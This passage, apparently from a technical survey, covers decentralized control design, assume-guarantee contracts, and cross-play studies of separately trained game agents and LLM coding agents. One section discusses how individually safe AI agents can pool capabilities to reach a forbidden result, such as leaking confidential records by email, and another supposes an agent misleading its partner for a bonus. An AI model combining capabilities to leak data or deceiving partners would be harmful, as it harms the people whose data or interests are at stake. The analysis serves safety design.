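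These results are discouraging, but they allow s to be arbitrarily large. Suppose designer 2 knows that s lies between −1 and 1, and cancels half of the push. In the worst case, s = 1 or −1, the total cost in the chain is 0.625, about 4% higher than the 0.6 that a designer who knew s could reach. So a rough limit on how strongly subsystems affect one another can be almost as useful as the exact coefficients.

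Tanaka and Langbort, in *Communication Complexity in the Distributed Design of Linear Quadratic Optimal Controllers*, reach a similar conclusion by counting how many numbers must be sent. Two parties each know half of a model with 2n state variables and 2n inputs, and both report to a central designer. In discrete time, they must send all 8n² coefficients for the designer to be able to calculate the optimal controller for every such system, if we rule out tricks such as encoding two numbers in the digits of one.

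Designing a nearly optimal controller can require less communication if every party already knows a nominal system close to the real one. Each party then reports only a first-order estimate of how its deviations from the nominal system would change the optimal controller. The controller's error grows with the square of the deviations, and the resulting performance loss grows with the square of that error, so halving the deviations cuts the loss to about a sixteenth. For continuous-time systems with n = 10, this approach requires at most 710 numbers instead of 800, so it may reduce communication only modestly.

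In continuous time, Langbort and Delvenne found that the worst-case ratio without communication is unbounded. This is probably because a controller can no longer remove a deviation in a single step, before it spreads. How fast the controller should remove it depends on how strongly the neighbours react to it, which the designer does not know.

### Two stable loops that are unstable together

Suppose each of two rooms has a heater and a thermostat. Let yᵢ be the temperature of room i relative to its target, and uᵢ the heater setting relative to the one that would keep both rooms on target. Each heater warms its own room with a gain of 1 and the other room with a gain of c:

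dy₁/dt = −y₁ + u₁ + c·u₂

dy₂/dt = −y₂ + u₂ + c·u₁.

Each room is a first-order lag, so its temperature approaches its final value exponentially after a change in heating. Each thermostat is an integral controller, which changes the heater setting uᵢ at a rate proportional to the error yᵢ, so duᵢ/dt = −k·yᵢ.

If only one loop is running, e^(st) is a solution when s² + s + k = 0. For every positive k, both roots have negative real parts, so disturbances die out. Two designers who each test one room will find that any positive gain is stable.

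When both loops run, adding and subtracting the equations gives one condition for the sum of the temperatures and one for their difference:

s² + s + k(1 + c) = 0

s² + s + k(1 − c) = 0.

If c is between 0 and 1, both parts decay to zero. If c exceeds 1, the last term of the second equation is negative, so one value of s is positive and the difference between the rooms grows.

If room 1 is slightly cold and room 2 slightly warm, thermostat 1 turns its heater up and thermostat 2 turns its heater down. But each heater mainly affects the other room, so room 1 loses more heat from heater 2 than it gains from heater 1. Room 1 gets colder and room 2 gets warmer, so both thermostats react more strongly.

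Cautious tuning slows this instability but does not prevent it. With c = 1.5 and k = 1, the difference doubles about every 1.9 time units. With k = 0.01, it doubles about every 139 time units, which gives the operators longer to notice. *Interaction Measures for Systems Under Decentralized Control* (Grosdidier, 1986) describes the instability as a known problem in chemical plants, where engineers usually control each output with its own simple controller.

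Connecting each thermostat to the other heater solves the problem. The gain within each loop is then c and the gain between loops is 1, so the pair is stable for every positive k when c exceeds 1. The change costs nothing, but only someone who knows both gains can see that it is necessary.

Engineers often choose such pairings with the relative gain, which Bristol introduced in 1966. It is the steady effect of an input on its output when the other controller is off, divided by the effect when the other controller holds its own output constant. In the example, holding y₂ at zero requires u₂ = −c·u₁, which changes the steady effect of u₁ on y₁ from 1 to 1 − c², so the relative gain is 1/(1 − c²). For c = 1.5 it is −0.8, and the minus sign means that switching on the second loop reverses the effect of the first heater.

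Grosdidier also gives a corrected version of an older test by Niederlinski, which applies to any number of loops with integral controllers. The test uses the determinant of the matrix of steady gains from every input to every output, divided by the product of the gains within the loops. Under some technical conditions, if the loops are stable alone and this ratio is negative, the complete system is unstable at every common controller gain. In the two-room example, the ratio is 1 − c².

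A positive result guarantees that some gain is stable with two loops, but not with three. Suppose three rooms have gains of 1 within each loop and 1.5 between every pair. One combination of the temperatures has an effective gain of 4, and two others have gains of −0.5. The determinant is 4 × (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 1, which is positive even though two combinations are unstable. The test can therefore rule out some sets of loops, but passing it does not guarantee stability.

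### Bounds that allow designers to work apart

A certificate must limit how strongly each loop responds. Let |hᵢ(ω)| be the size of loop i's response to a target that oscillates at frequency ω, when the designer ignores all effects between loops. A value of 1 means the output swings as far as its target.

The interaction measure that Grosdidier developed with Manfred Morari compares the real plant with a simplified one in which the effects between loops are zero. At each frequency, it reduces the relative difference between the two plants to a single number μ. If the plant itself and each separate loop are stable, and

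|hᵢ(ω)| < 1/μ(ω)

for every loop and every frequency, then the complete system is stable. For two loops, μ is the square root of the size of the product of the two gains between loops, divided by the product of the two gains within them. In the two-room example this is simply c.

Calculating μ requires a model of the whole plant, so somebody has to do some joint work first. Afterwards, each designer needs only a model of their own subsystem and the curve 1/μ. The designers can choose and change their controllers without consulting one another, as long as every loop stays below the curve.

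The bound also excludes some controllers that would work. Integral control makes |h| equal to 1 for very slow changes, so the bound correctly requires c to be below 1. But at k = 1, the response of each loop rises to 1.155 at intermediate frequencies. If c = 0.9, the limit is 1/0.9 = 1.111, so the designers must reduce k to about 0.89, even though the pair is stable for every positive k. The bound depends only on the size of each response and not its timing, so it has to be strict enough for the worst timing that responses of that size could have.

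Stability does not ensure good performance either. With c = 0.9 and k = 0.5, the loops are within the bound, but the difference between the rooms dies out with a time constant of about 19, compared with 2 for one loop running alone. Grosdidier warns that a system can pass the test and still behave very badly.

Grosdidier's examples include a published design for a distillation column with four outputs and four inputs. The published pairing of inputs with outputs becomes unstable if an operator switches off any of three particular loops, however engineers tune the loops. Of the 24 possible pairings, only one allows integral control within the bound. In simulations with that pairing, the loops were stable but disturbed one another considerably.

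In the same example, the designers can relax the bound by telling one another how quickly their loops will respond, without revealing their controllers. If the fourth designer knows only the common limit, that loop's time constant must be at least about 10 minutes. If the other three commit to time constants of 45 minutes, the fourth can use 2 minutes.

Skogestad and Morari (1989), in *Robust Performance of Decentralized Control Systems by Independent Designs*, extended this approach from stability to performance. They calculate limits for each loop that ensure the whole system meets a performance target for every plant within a stated range of uncertainty. At each frequency, a loop can satisfy its limits either by following its setpoint closely, which is usually practical for slow changes, or by responding very little, which is usually practical for fast ones. A separate stability condition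 must hold at every frequency.

Their example is a distillation column with two loops and 10% uncertainty in the effect of each input. They gave both controllers the same gain, which stays within the limits at any value between about 0.06 and 0.25. At the gain they chose, an exact test of the complete system gave 0.63. Any result up to 1 is acceptable, so the limits had left a considerable margin unused. They also found that the loops' effects on each other can sometimes make the complete system perform better than its separate loops.

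Skogestad and Morari proved that no looser limit of this kind would be safe. For any controllers that exceed the limits but still work, there are others with responses of the same size that fail. A designer who cannot stay within the limits can still build the controllers and apply the exact test to the complete system, but then the controllers are no longer designed independently.

### Closing one loop at a time

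Sequential design accounts for the controllers already in place, which these bounds ignore. In the two-room example with c = 1.5, suppose an engineer first installs loop 1 with k₁ = 1. With loop 1 running, the engineer then measures a steady gain from heater 2 to room 2 of 1 − c² = −1.25. The sign has changed, so the engineer gives the second controller a negative gain, such as k₂ = −0.1. The complete system is stable, and the slowest disturbance dies out with a time constant of about 4.5.

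The second controller now depends on the first. Loop 1 stays stable if loop 2 fails, but if loop 1 fails, loop 2 turns its heater the wrong way and drives room 2 away from its target. Skogestad and Morari criticise sequential design for this weakness. Loops that meet their bounds, by contrast, stay stable if any one of them fails.

In Hovd and Skogestad's procedure, the engineer designs the fastest loop first, using a rough estimate of how the later loops will behave. They tested it on a plant with three outputs, where the first two loops strongly disturb the third. They measured performance by the shortest response time they could guarantee for every output considered, despite uncertainty about the inputs. This was 8.5 minutes for the third loop's output alone, 11 minutes with the second loop added, and 18 minutes with all three. Tuning all the controllers simultaneously gave 16 minutes,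 so the sequential design was about 12% slower than the best joint design they could find.

Hovd and Skogestad's early estimates differed considerably from the final responses, so the estimates do not have to be accurate. Leaving them out can be much worse. A conventional method, which tunes each loop alone and then weakens all of them by a common factor, performed poorly on the same plant. It gave the designers of the first two loops no reason to slow them down for the sake of the third.

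| | What each loop's designer needs | Stability when loops fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent design within bounds** | The loop's own model and the bounds | Guaranteed if any loop fails |
| **Sequential design** | A model of the plant and the earlier controllers | Guaranteed if loops fail in reverse order |
| **Simultaneous tuning** | A model of the whole plant | Not guaranteed unless the designer adds it as a requirement |

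### Promises about effects

An assume-guarantee contract makes the idea behind these bounds explicit. Each component's designer promises that the component's effects on the others will stay within certain limits, provided that their effects on it stay within limits of their own.

Suppose two components have the states

x₁(t+1) = c·x₂(t) + w₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = c·x₁(t) + w₂(t),

where c is positive and the disturbances w₁ and w₂ are never larger than 1 in size. Each designer promises to keep the component's state between −M and M if the other component has stayed within the same range so far. The first designer can keep this promise if cM + 1 is at most M, and the second needs the same condition. For c = 1/2, the smallest possible M is 2.

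The delay between cause and effect keeps the two promises from being circular, even though each depends on the other. If both states start within the range, neither can leave it in the first step, so both promises still hold in the second step, and so on. The smallest M is 1/(1 − c), which is 10 when c = 0.9. If c is 1 or more, no such contract exists, and the designers must change the controllers or the connection between the components.

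A contract of this kind lets builders replace components. The second designer can install a different controller without telling the first, as long as it keeps x₂ within the agreed range. The joint design of a team with a partially nested information structure did not guarantee that a component could be replaced this way, because one component could rely on the other's exact rule.

A contract with fixed limits can also be too cautious. Suppose a third component responds to the difference x₁ − x₂. The contract allows each state to be anywhere between −2 and 2, so the third component's designer has to prepare for a difference as large as 4. If the same disturbance drives both states, they may always stay within 0.1 of each other, but the contract does not include this information.

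In *Design of Robust Decentralized Controllers via Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Lin and Bitar (2020) reduce this problem by choosing the contract and the controllers together. The contract covers measurements that one controller receives but that another controller's actions can influence in ways the first cannot reconstruct. The designer treats these measurements as disturbances that may take any value in an ellipsoid, and requires the controllers to keep the real values inside it. Lin and Bitar optimise the ellipsoid's position, size and tilt, where the tilt can represent two quantities moving together. Standard software can do this optimisation efficiently under some simplifying restrictions.

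Lin and Bitar tested the method on three connected subsystems over 15 time steps, with limits on how large the states could become. In a version with a partially nested structure, where the contract is not needed, the controllers appeared to be optimal over most of the range of limits tested. An earlier contract method performed worse across the whole range, partly because it treated every physical effect between subsystems as an unknown disturbance. Lin and Bitar's method does this only where a controller lacks the information to work out what happened.

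This is joint design because one optimisation chooses the contract and all the controllers. But once the contract exists, another designer can check a replacement component against it without redesigning the rest. A replacement that meets the contract may perform worse than a new joint design, but it will not break the limits.

### Safe agents that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies the question to AI agents that combine tools and abilities. Its model has a set of capabilities, some of them forbidden, and a list of rules. Under each rule, an agent that has every capability in a given group can obtain another. An agent is safe if it cannot reach a forbidden capability by repeatedly applying the rules to the capabilities it already has.

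The theorem is that two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe when they pool their capabilities. Its minimal example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. The first agent has u₁ and the second has u₂, so each is safe alone, but together they can reach f. For example, if one agent can read confidential customer records and another can send email outside the company, they could leak a record together but not separately.

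The failure requires a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one condition, any capability the pair reaches would derive from a single starting capability. Whichever agent had that starting capability could have reached the same result alone, so checking each agent separately would be enough.

Checking every pair is not always enough either. If f required three capabilities held by three different agents, every pair would pass but the group of three would fail.

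Spera acknowledges that the proof is very simple and that logicians and security engineers have long known similar facts. The paper is useful mainly for applying them to agents. It reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This figure suggests that rules with several conditions are common, but it doesn't measure how often they lead to danger. Spera works at the AI company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the checking method.

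If the rules are known, checking a group jointly is easy. A program pools all the agents' capabilities, applies every rule it can until nothing new appears, and looks for a forbidden result. The work grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list. Writing a complete list is harder, and a missing rule can make a dangerous group appear safe.

The theorem shows that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone. The two-room example shows the same for stability, since each loop was stable alone at every gain. In both cases, testing a component in isolation gives no information about how it affects its neighbours.

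A contract contains that missing information. The builder of the first agent could promise that none of its messages ever contains a confidential record. The builder of the second could promise that its emails contain only material from those messages and from its own files, which hold no records. Somebody then has to check three things:

- Each agent keeps its promise as long as the other does.
- Each assumption that a builder makes is covered by a promise from the other.
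- The promises together exclude the forbidden outcome.

The first check examines one agent at a time. The other two examine the group, using only the promises and not the agents' internal workings. If the builders had promised only that the first agent cannot send email and that the second cannot read records, the third check would fail, because those promises still allow the first agent to pass a record to the second.

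Spera's theorem does not contradict this method, because the theorem assumes that the agents pool everything they have, and a checked interface limits what they can pool. In the example, the second agent never obtains a record's contents, so the rule that would produce a leak cannot apply.

The guarantee covers only the connections that the contract describes. If both agents can also open a shared folder, the first might save a record there and the second might attach the file to an email. The promises also have to hold when the agents are connected, which is hard to establish by testing language-model agents separately if they behave differently together. It is safer to enforce the most important limits outside the agents, for example with file permissions that stop the first agent from writing anywhere the second can read, and a filter on the messages between them.

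## Agents designed apart and then paired

Designers can write a contract between components only if they know in advance which components will meet. Driverless cars from different companies meet on the road without such a contract, and software agents from different developers may too. Researchers study these meetings with cross-play experiments, which come close to directly measuring the loss from separate design.

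The experimenters train a new pair of agents together in each of several independent runs, which differ only in their random starting values, or seeds. They then pair the first agent from each run with the second agent from every other run, so ten runs give ten original pairs and 90 mixed ones. The average score of the original pairs is the self-play score, and the average score of the mixed pairs is the cross-play score. The agents have the same observations in both tests, so distributed information cannot explain a lower cross-play score.

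In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used cross-play as an easy-to-run test of whether agents can work with an unfamiliar partner without practice. They call this setting zero-shot coordination. Designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on the behaviour it produces.

### Cat and Dog

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a two-move game called Cat and Dog. A sender sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, but a guesser on the other side of a wall does not. The sender can turn on a light on the guesser's side or leave it off, both without penalty. The sender can also remove the wall, which lowers the team's reward by 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. The guesser then either names the animal, which earns 10 if right and loses 10 if wrong, or gives up for a reward of 0.5.

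The team's payoff depends on how the two rules fit together:

| | Guesser reads "on" as cat | Guesser reads "on" as dog | Guesser gives up unless the wall is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender uses "on" for cat** | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| **Sender uses "on" for dog** | −10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| **Sender removes the wall** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Someone who designs both agents will choose one of the two codes and earn 10. A decision-maker who saw the animal could not earn more, so the loss from distributed information is zero.

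Two designers who work apart cannot tell from this table which code the other has chosen. If each picks a code by tossing a coin, they earn 10 half the time and lose 10 half the time, for an average of 0. Removing the wall earns 5 in every column. If p is the probability that the guesser uses the same code, relying on the light earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which exceeds 5 only if p is above 3/4. So a careful separate designer removes the wall unless there is good reason to expect a particular code. Removing the wall earns 5 less than joint design, while picking codes at random earns an average of 10 less.

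The careful pair in the bottom right corner is also a part-by-part optimum. If only the sender changes and switches to the light, it gets 0.5 because the guesser doesn't trust the light. If only the guesser changes how it reads the light, the result stays the same because the sender still removes the wall.

Ordinary self-play training designs the agents jointly, so they settle on a shared code. Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs this way. When they mixed agents across runs, about half of all the pairings earned 10 and the others lost 10, depending on whether the two agents had learned the same code.

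### Other-Play

A second small game shows how a training method can avoid arbitrary choices. Two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair trained together will settle on one of the nine and earn 1. If two players trained separately each pick one of the nine, they will match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth.

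Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, leads both strangers to the odd lever. Its designer first lists the symmetries of the game, which are the ways of relabelling its states and actions that change nothing important. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. In every training game, the method applies a random symmetry φ to the partner's rule, and so maximises

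E_φ[J(g₁, φ(g₂))]

instead of J(g₁, g₂). An agent that chooses lever 3 will now usually find its partner at some other lever, so training moves it to the one lever that no shuffle affects. In Cat and Dog, swapping the two animals is a symmetry. A light code would fail in half of the training games and average 0, while removing the wall would still earn 5.

Hu and colleagues prove that if every designer uses Other-Play, nobody gains by switching to a different training method, and no other method with this property gives a higher payoff. The proof assumes that designers cannot use labels, such as the order in which the levers are numbered.

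They then tested the method on Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token on a hint that points out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The team must play each colour's cards in order from 1 to 5, and a perfect score is 25.

Twelve agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with their own partners (self-play) and 2.52 with one another (cross-play). In one mismatched pair, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner read the same hint as "play your second card". Other-Play prevents such codes by shuffling the colours separately for each player. It raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. Training the agents to also predict whether each card is safe to play or discard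 raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without Other-Play and to 22.07 with it.

The benefit also extended to human partners in a small test. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with each type of agent, averaging 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Other-Play removes only the conventions that a relabelling would break. One of the Other-Play agents used the rule that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", which still works however the colours are relabelled. The designer also has to know the symmetries, which may be hard to find when the problem is less tidy than a card game.

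### Off-Belief Learning

The 2021 method removes conventions by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. It starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually random play. The new policy, π₁, is optimal under the assumption that all past actions came from π₀ and all future actions will come from π₁.

In Cat and Dog, the guesser then treats a lit bulb as the result of random play, so it learns nothing about the animal from the light. Guessing is worth 0 on average and giving up is worth 0.5, so the guesser gives up. The sender anticipates this and values using the light at 0.5. It values ending the game at 1 and removing the wall at 5, because the guesser will then see the animal and guess correctly.

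Treating the past and future separately matters here. An older approach trains an agent to respond as well as possible to a partner that always plays at random. A sender trained this way ends the game for a reward of 1, because otherwise the team would give up 5 in reward for information that a random guesser would not use.

Hu and colleagues prove that Off-Belief Learning has only one solution for a given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Designers who agree on both can therefore train their agents separately and get compatible ones. The theorem requires the players to move in turn. If two players must press the same one of two equal buttons at the same moment, there is no past action to reinterpret, and the method may settle on either button. Designers can fix this by imposing an artificial order of moves, but they may then have to agree on the order.

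The method can also reintroduce conventions in a controlled way. If π₁ becomes the new π₀, the next policy interprets a hint as coming from a player who shares useful facts. Each repetition adds one level of such reasoning. The Hanabi scores show the effect:

| Training method | Own partner | Partner from another run | Partner that imitates human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
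| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 uses no conventions and still scores nearly 21. Private conventions therefore add only about three points for a self-play pair that shares them, but lower the score by more than 21 points when the partners come from different runs.

### Language models in minimal games

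Language models read a game as text, so its wording can suggest a convention that has no basis in the payoffs. In November, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested whether this helps the models work with unfamiliar partners (*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, 2026). In one set of experiments, five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote programs to play nine small games. The instructions explained cross-play and told the models to aim for a high score in it.

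The programs for Cat and Dog averaged 9.75 with their own partners, 2.41 with other programs by the same model, and −0.51 with programs by other models, which is about what coin tossing would give. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were each almost perfectly consistent. Their programs scored 9.54 and 10.00, respectively, with others by the same model, but −3.03 and −1.63 with programs by other models.

Many programs derived a code from the order of the words. Some matched "cat" with "light on", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and so matched "cat" with "light off". Such a code is also fragile, because in a German version of the game, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) alphabetically.

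Models that chose each move directly, without writing a program, made similar mistakes. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that any code would be arbitrary, but it used one anyway to avoid the penalty for removing the wall. GPT-5.2, as the guesser, wrote that the opposite code was natural. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of trials instead of about 75%. But it switched on the light whatever the animal was, so the signal was useless even to a copy.

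Labels sometimes help separately designed agents coordinate, though. In a small card game with two equally good codes worth 10 and a safe choice worth 8, programs written by different models averaged 9.53. Nearly all the programs matched the first card with the first letter and the second card with the last. A designer who ignores labels, as Other-Play requires, would take the safe choice and score 8.

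Hayler and colleagues also tested a remedy in which every designer gives their agent a short instruction to avoid any signalling convention that another equivalent one could replace. With this instruction, models that chose moves directly removed the wall in every pairing and earned 5. For paired programs written by different models, the average rose from −0.51 to 4.46. This is a small amount of joint design, because the designers still work separately but agree on a principle before they know the game.

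The same text made agents too cautious in a ten-round version of the game, where a pair can guess in the first round and learn from the result which code works. If the sender keeps its code and only the guesser adapts, the pair earns 100 or 80, depending on the first guess. Without the added text, the models averaged 95.8 and 82.7 when paired with copies of themselves, but with it they took the safe choice in every round and earned 50.

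### Coding agents in longer games

A second study from November 2026 reached a much more optimistic result. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave newer models up to two hours to write a program, test it in simulated games and revise it. Each run started in a fresh workspace with a description of the game, a template program and testing tools, but no internet access or information about the other runs. The researchers also reworded the instructions each time. The finished programs then played without further help from a model. The two studies share some authors, so the contrast does not come from rival research groups.

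The main test was Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen but only one can see the recipe. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The six standard layouts differ in how the cooks can share the recipe. In the demonstration layouts, the informed cook can put the first ingredient into a shared pot. In the button layouts, either cook can press a button that displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. The adaptation layouts have neither aid, so the cooks must work out a code from the results of their deliveries.

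The table gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score. The last column is the highest self-play score of any method in the study.

| Layout | Reinforcement-learning self-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Best self-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 → 36 | 198 → 191 | 200 → 196 | 207 |
| Demonstration, wide | 195 → 40 | 213 → 211 | 212 → 203 | 213 |
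| Button, simple | 154 → −55 | 138 → 137 | 134 → 134 | 156 |
| Button, ring | 164 → −12 | 152 → 150 | 158 → 130 | 165 |
| Adaptation, simple | 145 → −81 | 161 → 155 | 174 → 172 | 180 |
| Adaptation, wide | 194 → −30 | 214 → 177 | 231 → 218 | 231 |

On the simple demonstration layout, reinforcement-learning agents lost most of their score when they were paired with unfamiliar partners, while Astra's programs lost about 4%. Programs written by different models also worked well together. In every tested configuration of Overcooked V2 and of Yokai, another cooperative game, they beat the best earlier cross-play results for agents trained by a single method.

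Astra's small drop understates its loss from separate design. Astra was told to do well with strangers, so even its original pairs are not fully joint designs. A better estimate is the best score any pair has achieved minus the cross-play score. On the simple button layout, Astra's programs drop by only one point, but they score 19 points below the best self-play pair. The programs probably give up points to use the button, much as the careful sender in Cat and Dog does to remove the wall, while a trained pair uses a private code without losing any. Weaker play may also explain part of the difference.

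The programs for the adaptation layouts are more elaborate. One of Astra's senders places a marker on a counter and records which ingredient the cook then uses. It repeats markers that worked and tries others if the cook does nothing. A cook written by Fable 5.1 keeps probabilities for 17 explanations of what its partner's position and direction mean, including that they mean nothing.

These layouts also have the largest remaining gaps. On the wide layout, Astra falls from 214 to 177 and Claude Opus 5 from 209 to 120. One plausible reason is that the two programs change their codes at the same time and repeatedly fail to match, like the three designers in an earlier example who all readjusted at once. GPT-5.6 Sol drops only from 214 to 202, so a large loss is not inevitable on this layout.

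### What could explain the difference

Newer models are part of the explanation. Chirra and colleagues also had models write a program in one step without testing it, a set-up close to that of Hayler and colleagues. On the simple demonstration layout, the cross-play score was 56 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 88 for Sol and 151 for Astra. Astra's untested programs beat the strongest reinforcement-learning method in nine of ten game settings.

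But a newer model isn't always enough. Hayler and colleagues tried three recent models on Cat and Dog, letting them choose each move directly. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6% to 11% of trials, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at the lowest reasoning-effort setting but did in 74% of trials at the highest. Both models wrote mostly compatible programs for Overcooked V2.

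Repeated testing also helped. Revised programs scored higher in cross-play than a model's first attempt in all 30 comparisons, and higher than single-step answers in 25. The models had no access to programs from other runs, although Fable 5.1 wrote some alternative partners to test its programs. Much of the gain seems to come from better play in general. Sol's single-step programs for the simple demonstration layout scored 95 in self-play and 88 in cross-play, so they were already fairly compatible but not very good. Its revised programs scored 207 and 174.

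Testing a program with its own partner can also strengthen a private convention. For the simple button layout, Sol's single-step programs scored 130 both with their own partners (self-play) and with strangers (cross-play). Revision raised the self-play score to 149, while the cross-play score was 129. When the researchers instead asked for the highest self-play score, the more capable models produced larger gaps between the two scores. These models can evidently write programs that work with strangers or programs that rely on a private convention, and the stated objective affects which they write.

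The instructions for the main experiment also included a warning against private conventions, which may explain part of the contrast. Hayler and colleagues added a similar remedy in only some of their tests. The games also differ, since a cook who misreads a signal has time to correct the mistake, but a wrong guess ends Cat and Dog.

Shared training data is harder to assess. Models trained on much of the same text may have seen the same games, or may share habits such as putting the first option on the left. Chirra and colleagues asked the models what they knew about Overcooked V2. Astra could not name any of the six layouts and two Claude models named all six, but no model could redraw one exactly. The researchers also made two new layouts. Astra's programs fell from 74 to 66 on one and from 81 to 77 on the other, while reinforcement-learning agents fell from 90 to 31 and from 80 to 36.

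This is good evidence against memorised solutions, but it doesn't rule out shared habits. Six runs of one model all come from the same designer, and even different companies' models may tend to produce the same code. If such habits explain the compatibility, the agents may not be compatible with a partner whose designer learned from different material.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same models the same small games with testing, the warning, both, or neither. Neither study did this for the newest coding agents.

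### Conventions written down in advance

Human Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game. In the H-group conventions, a published set, a player normally discards their oldest unhinted card, so a hint of "5" on that card means the player should keep it. Such conventions are designed jointly, but each player can learn to use them alone.

Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents the basic level of these conventions and paired the programs the agents wrote with the Will-Hanabi bot, which hobbyists built to follow the same conventions. They also tested the programs with partners trained on records of human games.

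| Agent | Own partner | Partner from another run | Partners trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with varied play | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no conventions | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, written conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no conventions | 13.82 | 13.19 | 4.88 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, written conventions | 1.54 | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.28 |
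| Neural network guided by Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

With the written conventions, Astra's programs came close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The same conventions left the weaker Luna almost unable to play, even with its own partner. A convention helps only if each designer implements it correctly, and the four models tested were better at recalling the conventions (83% to 89% of the points) than at applying them to worked examples (42% to 75%).

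A convention can also make an agent slightly worse with partners who do not follow it exactly. With partners trained on human games, Fable 5.1's score fell from 19.34 to 18.17 after it received the conventions, although Astra's rose a little.

The programs play Hanabi worse than neural networks, perhaps because code that tracks a long history of hints is hard to write. The last row of the table shows a combination of the two. The researchers trained a network by self-play and penalized it whenever it departed from the actions of Astra's program, so it learned to play skillfully while following the program's convention. This network scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with itself.

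### Is swapping seeds a strong enough test?

Most cross-play experiments change only the random seed. Two companies that implement the same method would also make different programming choices, so the usual test might be too easy. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues checked this for Other-Play in the game Yokai in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026).

The researchers built 22 versions of the method, which differed in details such as the type of neural network and the learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds. Partners from the same version averaged 4.89, and partners from different versions averaged 4.85. The difference is well within the margin of error, so varying the seed appears to be a reasonable substitute for varying the implementation in this case.

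The test was limited to one game and one method. A single team wrote all the versions, so the test leaves out the misunderstandings that arise when different people read the same specification. The researchers also discarded half of the versions for playing badly with their own partners, but a company might release a weak agent, and others would then have to work with it.

Pairing an agent with partners built by a different method is a much harder test. In the Hanabi table, reinforcement learning with varied play scores almost as well when agents from different seeds are paired, but its score falls to 11.64 with the partners trained on human games and to 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Its runs had probably all found similar conventions, which those partners did not share. A high cross-play score between seeds is therefore necessary for working with strangers but far from sufficient. In *A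 Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) also call cross-play between seeds an easily measured proxy for play with completely different partners. They report that agents trained by self-play can work with such partners if they receive the game as text instead of a fixed string of bits.

### What games with a common reward leave out

In all these games, the partners receive the same reward and have the same description of it, so they may misunderstand each other, but neither can gain by causing a misunderstanding. If the sender in Cat and Dog belonged to a company that earned a large bonus whenever the guesser said "dog", a shared code would no longer be enough, because the sender would have a reason to signal a dog every time. Only removing the wall would give the guesser reliable information. A program that learns its partner's code from early successes could also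 be exploited by a partner that signals honestly at first. High cross-play scores provide no evidence about how agents would behave when one partner can gain by misleading the other.

Designers at different companies may also unintentionally give their agents conflicting objectives. One designer may reward a delivery robot for speed while another penalizes damage. The two robots would then conflict over which should give way, even if each interpreted the other's signals perfectly.

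Average scores can also hide the failures that matter most for safety. Hayler and colleagues point out that a pair that always earns 8 has the same average as a pair that earns 10 in 80% of games and 0 in the rest, so they count failures separately. In Cat and Dog, programs by different models ended with a score of zero or below in 51% of games. A failure count still includes only outcomes that the game's rules penalise. Two agents that cooperate well could harm somebody whose interests are not in the reward, and the score would not change.

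Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the agents would coordinate safely or effectively with people outside a simulation. Both agents in an Overcooked V2 kitchen have exact information about its short list of actions and rules. Agents that meet in ordinary software or on a road may lack information about what their partner can do, or whether they have a partner.

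## Ensembles trained together or apart

The members of an ensemble only make predictions, which the combiner usually averages. They cannot misread each other's signals as the game-playing agents did, so separate training should do less harm here. Many experiments have even found that members trained apart make better ensembles than members trained together.

Members trained separately can form a better ensemble than members trained jointly, even though the best joint design is always at least as good as the best separate one, because joint training may not find the best joint design. Training adjusts the members in small steps to reduce their loss on a limited set of examples. A jointly trained ensemble might fit those examples well but predict new ones badly, or the steps might never reach a good fit. Researchers still disagree about which happens.

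### Loss and diversity

Suppose M members predict the numbers f₁, …, f_M for a target y, and the ensemble predicts their average f̄. Each member's error has two parts:

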